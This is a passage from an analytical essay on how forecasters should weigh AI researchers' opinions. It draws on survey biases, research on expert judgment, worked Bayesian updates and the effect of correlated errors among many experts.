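| Working with the largest models | Towards scale |
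| Remembering correct predictions and forgetting failed ones | Towards whichever side has won recently, which since 2012 has mostly been scale |

CSET's survey respondents expected algorithms to matter more in the next decade and compute to matter less. CSET suggested that this may partly reflect researchers' preferences, though it did not measure the effect. In a passage from its full report quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that researchers tend to see progress from brute force as "less interesting and valuable" than progress from approaches that need their knowledge and creativity. A strong bias seems unlikely, because the same respondents gave compute more credit than any other factor for progress in the past decade. People who disliked brute force enough to deny its value would probably have denied its past contribution too. But past results are hard to ignore, and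 a preference for clever methods could still affect what people expect next.

Researchers could also undervalue scale without any such preference. As Sutton pointed out, most of them plan around a fixed compute budget. A researcher who sees every gain come from a new idea is right that ideas drive progress at that budget, but that may not hold at a budget 1,000 times larger.

CSET found that researchers who use a lot of compute are more likely to believe in its importance, which suggests that people generalize from the scale they work at. In a CSET talk about the results, Micah Musser considered whether some researchers use much less compute than others because they lack access to it. The heaviest users were the keenest to get more, but if everyone wanted to do compute-heavy work and most people lacked access, the lightest users should have been the keenest. Musser suggested that researchers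 choose different kinds of work, and that those in low-compute fields would gain little from more compute. He also looked at about 160 well-known models and found that the most compute-intensive were overwhelmingly language models. A roboticist and a language researcher could therefore disagree about the importance of compute even though each describes their own field accurately.

People who work with the largest models have a different blind spot. CRA's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) argues that researchers are often too busy exploiting a successful approach to ask what comes next, and that the next approach is often obvious only in retrospect. Being so busy would lead them to expect too much from enlarging current systems. CRA is an association of computing researchers, whose members would benefit from more funding for alternatives.

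Evidence about commercial bias is mostly circumstantial. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, writes in *Bitter Economics* (2025) that the AI industry is building "systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions". His firm benefits if people believe this, though it may still be true. Working in industry was only weakly related to NLP researchers' opinions, so employers probably don't have a large effect on the views of most of their staff, though executives who are raising money could be different. A company's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, because it loses the money if it is wrong, but those beliefs can still be mistaken.

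Selective memory can make a lucky person look skilled. If 1,000 researchers answered five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and journalists might then ask those 31 for more predictions. People remember Sutskever's early confidence in large networks better than his early doubts about learning without labels. Looking at everything a person predicted, including the failures, corrects for this.

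### What research on expert judgment found

The best-known evidence on expert forecasts comes from politics and economics. For a book published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Simple algorithms did better than the experts, but Collins, reviewing the book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, because other people were worse.

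That study had no prizes or public winners, and Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so they may not have tried their hardest. A tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2013 rewarded accuracy. The winning team's best methods beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%. Training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters each contributed about 10%, and better ways of combining the forecasts contributed about 35%. So people can learn to forecast when their accuracy is scored, but few machine learning researchers have had that practice.

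In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care can often detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does, because there are early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers have no such signs to learn, because prices already reflect any useful public information. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that experience teaches accurately only if the task is predictable.

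The same person can be an expert at one task and not at a closely related one. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it typical. Confidence doesn't show where the skill ends, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak.

### Where researchers get feedback

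Someone who trains a series of similar models has nearly ideal conditions for developing reliable intuitions. The results follow a regular scaling law, and the researcher can predict the next model's loss, train it and check the prediction, often within days if the model is small. After many runs, the researcher's intuition that a curve looks wrong deserves attention.

Nobody has had practice at judging what is sufficient for AGI. If no one has built it, no researcher has found out whether a guess about what is missing was right. Researchers who are usually right about loss curves may feel equally confident about AGI, but their skill at predicting loss curves is little reason to trust their judgment about AGI.

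Predicting which tasks the next generation of models will be able to do falls somewhere in between. New models arrive several times a year, so researchers get feedback. But developers change the data and methods along with the size, so researchers may learn that models are improving quickly without learning why.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them, so his predictions came true. A company that spends nearly all its money on scaling has a milder version of this problem. Its successes will come from scaling, and it will never learn how well the ideas it didn't fund would have worked. Researchers who can test ideas only on small models will underrate any method that works well only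 at large scale.

Where cues are weak, simple rules do well because the rules are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, people were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But a rule needs many similar past cases and stable conditions. Trends in AI meet that requirement only until someone finds a new method, as happened with reasoning models.

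### Predictions about AI itself

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They expected the predictions to be poor because the task is unique, is hard to break into parts and offers almost no feedback. The predictions often differed by fifty years.

Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. It was a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016. The spreadsheet column that they took to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Rodney Brooks and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the groups again:

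| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who work on AGI do expect it sooner than other researchers, though the data are sparse. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. It could arise even if neither group knows more than the other, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

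Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", meaning progress through work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind and bad at predicting insight. Their 2012 example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster could show that AI needs no new insight. Anyone who predicts AGI by extending a trend in compute must therefore first defend the sufficiency claim.

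Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh later studied five famous statements about AI, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Five famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, but their conclusions agree with the research on other subjects.

### Turning an opinion into a number

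Bayes' rule shows how far an opinion should move a forecast:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before hearing the researcher's opinion. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the researcher would express this opinion if the event were going to happen, divided by the chance if it were not.

Suppose a trend gives a 70% chance that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index will rise by at least 14 points in the next year. A researcher who trains large models says it won't. For illustration, suppose such researchers would say this 30% of the time if the rise were coming and 60% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, and the calculation is:

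prior odds = 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33

posterior odds = 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.17

posterior probability = 1.17 / 2.17 = 54%

The ratios here and below are invented for illustration, because nobody has recorded enough researchers' statements and outcomes to measure them. If a sceptic would predict a slowdown 90% of the time whether or not the rise was coming, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 70%. If an executive who is raising money for larger models admits that the next one is disappointing, that is much more informative. Suppose the executive would say this 2% of the time if the rise were coming and 10% of the time if it were not. The ratio is then 0.2, and the forecast falls to 32%.

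A researcher's change of mind usually deserves more attention than an opinion they have long held. Slashdot quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the AAAI report, as saying that the vast investments in scaling, without comparable efforts to understand it, "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He may be right, but someone who has always thought so would probably have said the same whatever the latest models could do. Sutskever's doubts about pre-training were more surprising, though by then he had a commercial interest in them.

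The forecaster must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the researcher's doubt is based on the same index, the 70% already includes that information and the ratio should be close to 1.

### Why hundreds of researchers can count as three

If one researcher can move a forecast from 70% to 54%, several hundred might seem to settle the matter. They would come close only if their errors were independent. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance s², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

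s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. With an illustrative correlation r of 0.3, they count as 475 / 143.2, or about 3.3 independent people. Some may not have answered the question about AGI, but this hardly matters, because 150 people would also count as about 3.3. The effective number can't exceed 1 / r, however large the group is.

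| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 475 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 475 |
| 0.01 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The true correlation between researchers' errors is unknown, but it probably isn't close to zero, because researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and test the same models. A single surprise, such as the success of reasoning models, can therefore prove most of them wrong at once.

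The effective number gives a rough way to combine opinions. Suppose each doubter's opinion, taken alone, would halve the odds of the event (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). Ten independent doubters would cut a forecast of 70% to 0.2%. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.3, the ten count as only 2.7 independent people, and the forecast falls to 26%. Raising their number to 475 lowers it only to 19%. If 76% of the 475 doubted the event and the opinion of each of the other 24% would double the odds, the forecast would fall from 70% to only 41%.

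Agreement means more when people reach it from different evidence. Tetlock's team got much of its advantage from a formula that moved the group's average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. This makes sense if each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence and is cautious because the rest is missing. By the same reasoning, a forecaster would learn more from four people whose errors are nearly independent than from 475 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. The four could be a chip designer, a roboticist, an economist and someone who trains language models.

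### The case for trusting practitioners more

The best argument for trusting practitioners more is that some of them see results months before anyone else and decide what to try next. A researcher who has already tested an unreleased model is reporting a measurement as well as making a prediction. Someone who controls a company's budget knows whether it plans to use ten times more compute for reinforcement learning.

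This argument applies to only a few people at leading companies. Most survey respondents haven't seen the unreleased models, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't foresee what ChatGPT would do about three months later. Controlling a budget doesn't guarantee the result either. OpenAI's early staff could choose to train models to predict text, but some doubted it would work.

Intelligence analysts offer another test of whether inside knowledge improves forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the evidence and concluded that a prediction market of outsiders had done about as well as one of analysts with access to classified information. One reader replied that many of the analysts may have been answering questions outside their specialties, and also cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight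 than public information. Someone who hears a rumor from inside an AI company could easily give it too much weight for the same reason.

### The case for trusting them less

Practitioners seem to have some skill at forecasting AI, though the evidence is thin. If their judgment were worthless, they should do no better than people with no special knowledge, but they did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions in the tournament, and slightly better than a uniform guess at which milestones AI would reach. This is a reason to consider their views instead of only extending a trend, even though they have no feedback on the largest questions, give very different answers when the wording changes and share many errors.

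The wider research doesn't justify ignoring researchers' intuitions either. The review by technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The reviewers thought that a field as complex as machine learning might reward expertise, though with only 40% confidence.

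Extending a trend also requires judgment. In the CSET talk, Musser explained why he and Lohn had correctly forecast slower growth in training compute. If the trend as measured at the time had continued, training a single model would have cost as much as the annual US GDP by 2026. Someone who knows the field is more likely to notice that a trend is about to reach a physical or financial limit, or that a new method could break it.

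### Weights for different questions

The following ranges are rough judgments, not measurements. They show the most that an opinion should usually move a forecast that starts at 70%.

| Question | Likelihood ratio | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Next generation's performance, from someone who trains such models | 1/3 to 3 | 44% to 88% |
| Whether a named obstacle will fall by a given date, from someone who has tested current models on it | 1/2 to 2 | 54% to 82% |
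| Whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, from the whole field together | 2/3 to 1.5 | 61% to 78% |

A forecast of the next generation's performance should start with the measured trend and give most weight to people who have recently trained or tested large models. Their reasons are often more useful than their confidence. In Klein's premortem method, a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. A forecaster could ask practitioners to imagine that a year has passed and the trend has broken, then explain what happened. If several independently name the same shortage or new method, the forecaster should look for evidence of it.

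When researchers name an obstacle, they may be claiming that size alone won't remove it, or that it will last. They have a fairly good record on the first claim and a poor one on the second, because developers can change the data or the training method as well as the size. A forecast should therefore start with how long similar obstacles have lasted, and give weight to a researcher's opinion only after checking that they have tried a current model. An opinion based on a two-year-old model should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it should barely change the forecast.

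Determining what caused past progress requires experiments that vary one thing at a time. A researcher who ran such experiments may know which methods failed, which is valuable because failures often go unpublished. A general impression that compute or ideas drove progress adds little, since people who work at different scales will have seen different things. If the experimental results conflict, the forecaster should keep a range of estimates rather than pick the one most researchers favor.

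On whether scale is sufficient for AGI, one researcher's confidence either way should not move a forecast much, and the same view from several hundred should move it only a little more. Disagreement among researchers is a reason to widen the forecast's range of dates, including towards earlier ones. Their views on what is missing are more useful. If a researcher says that AGI needs a model that can keep learning on the job without losing old skills, the forecaster can watch whether the next few models acquire that ability and what developers had to change to get it.
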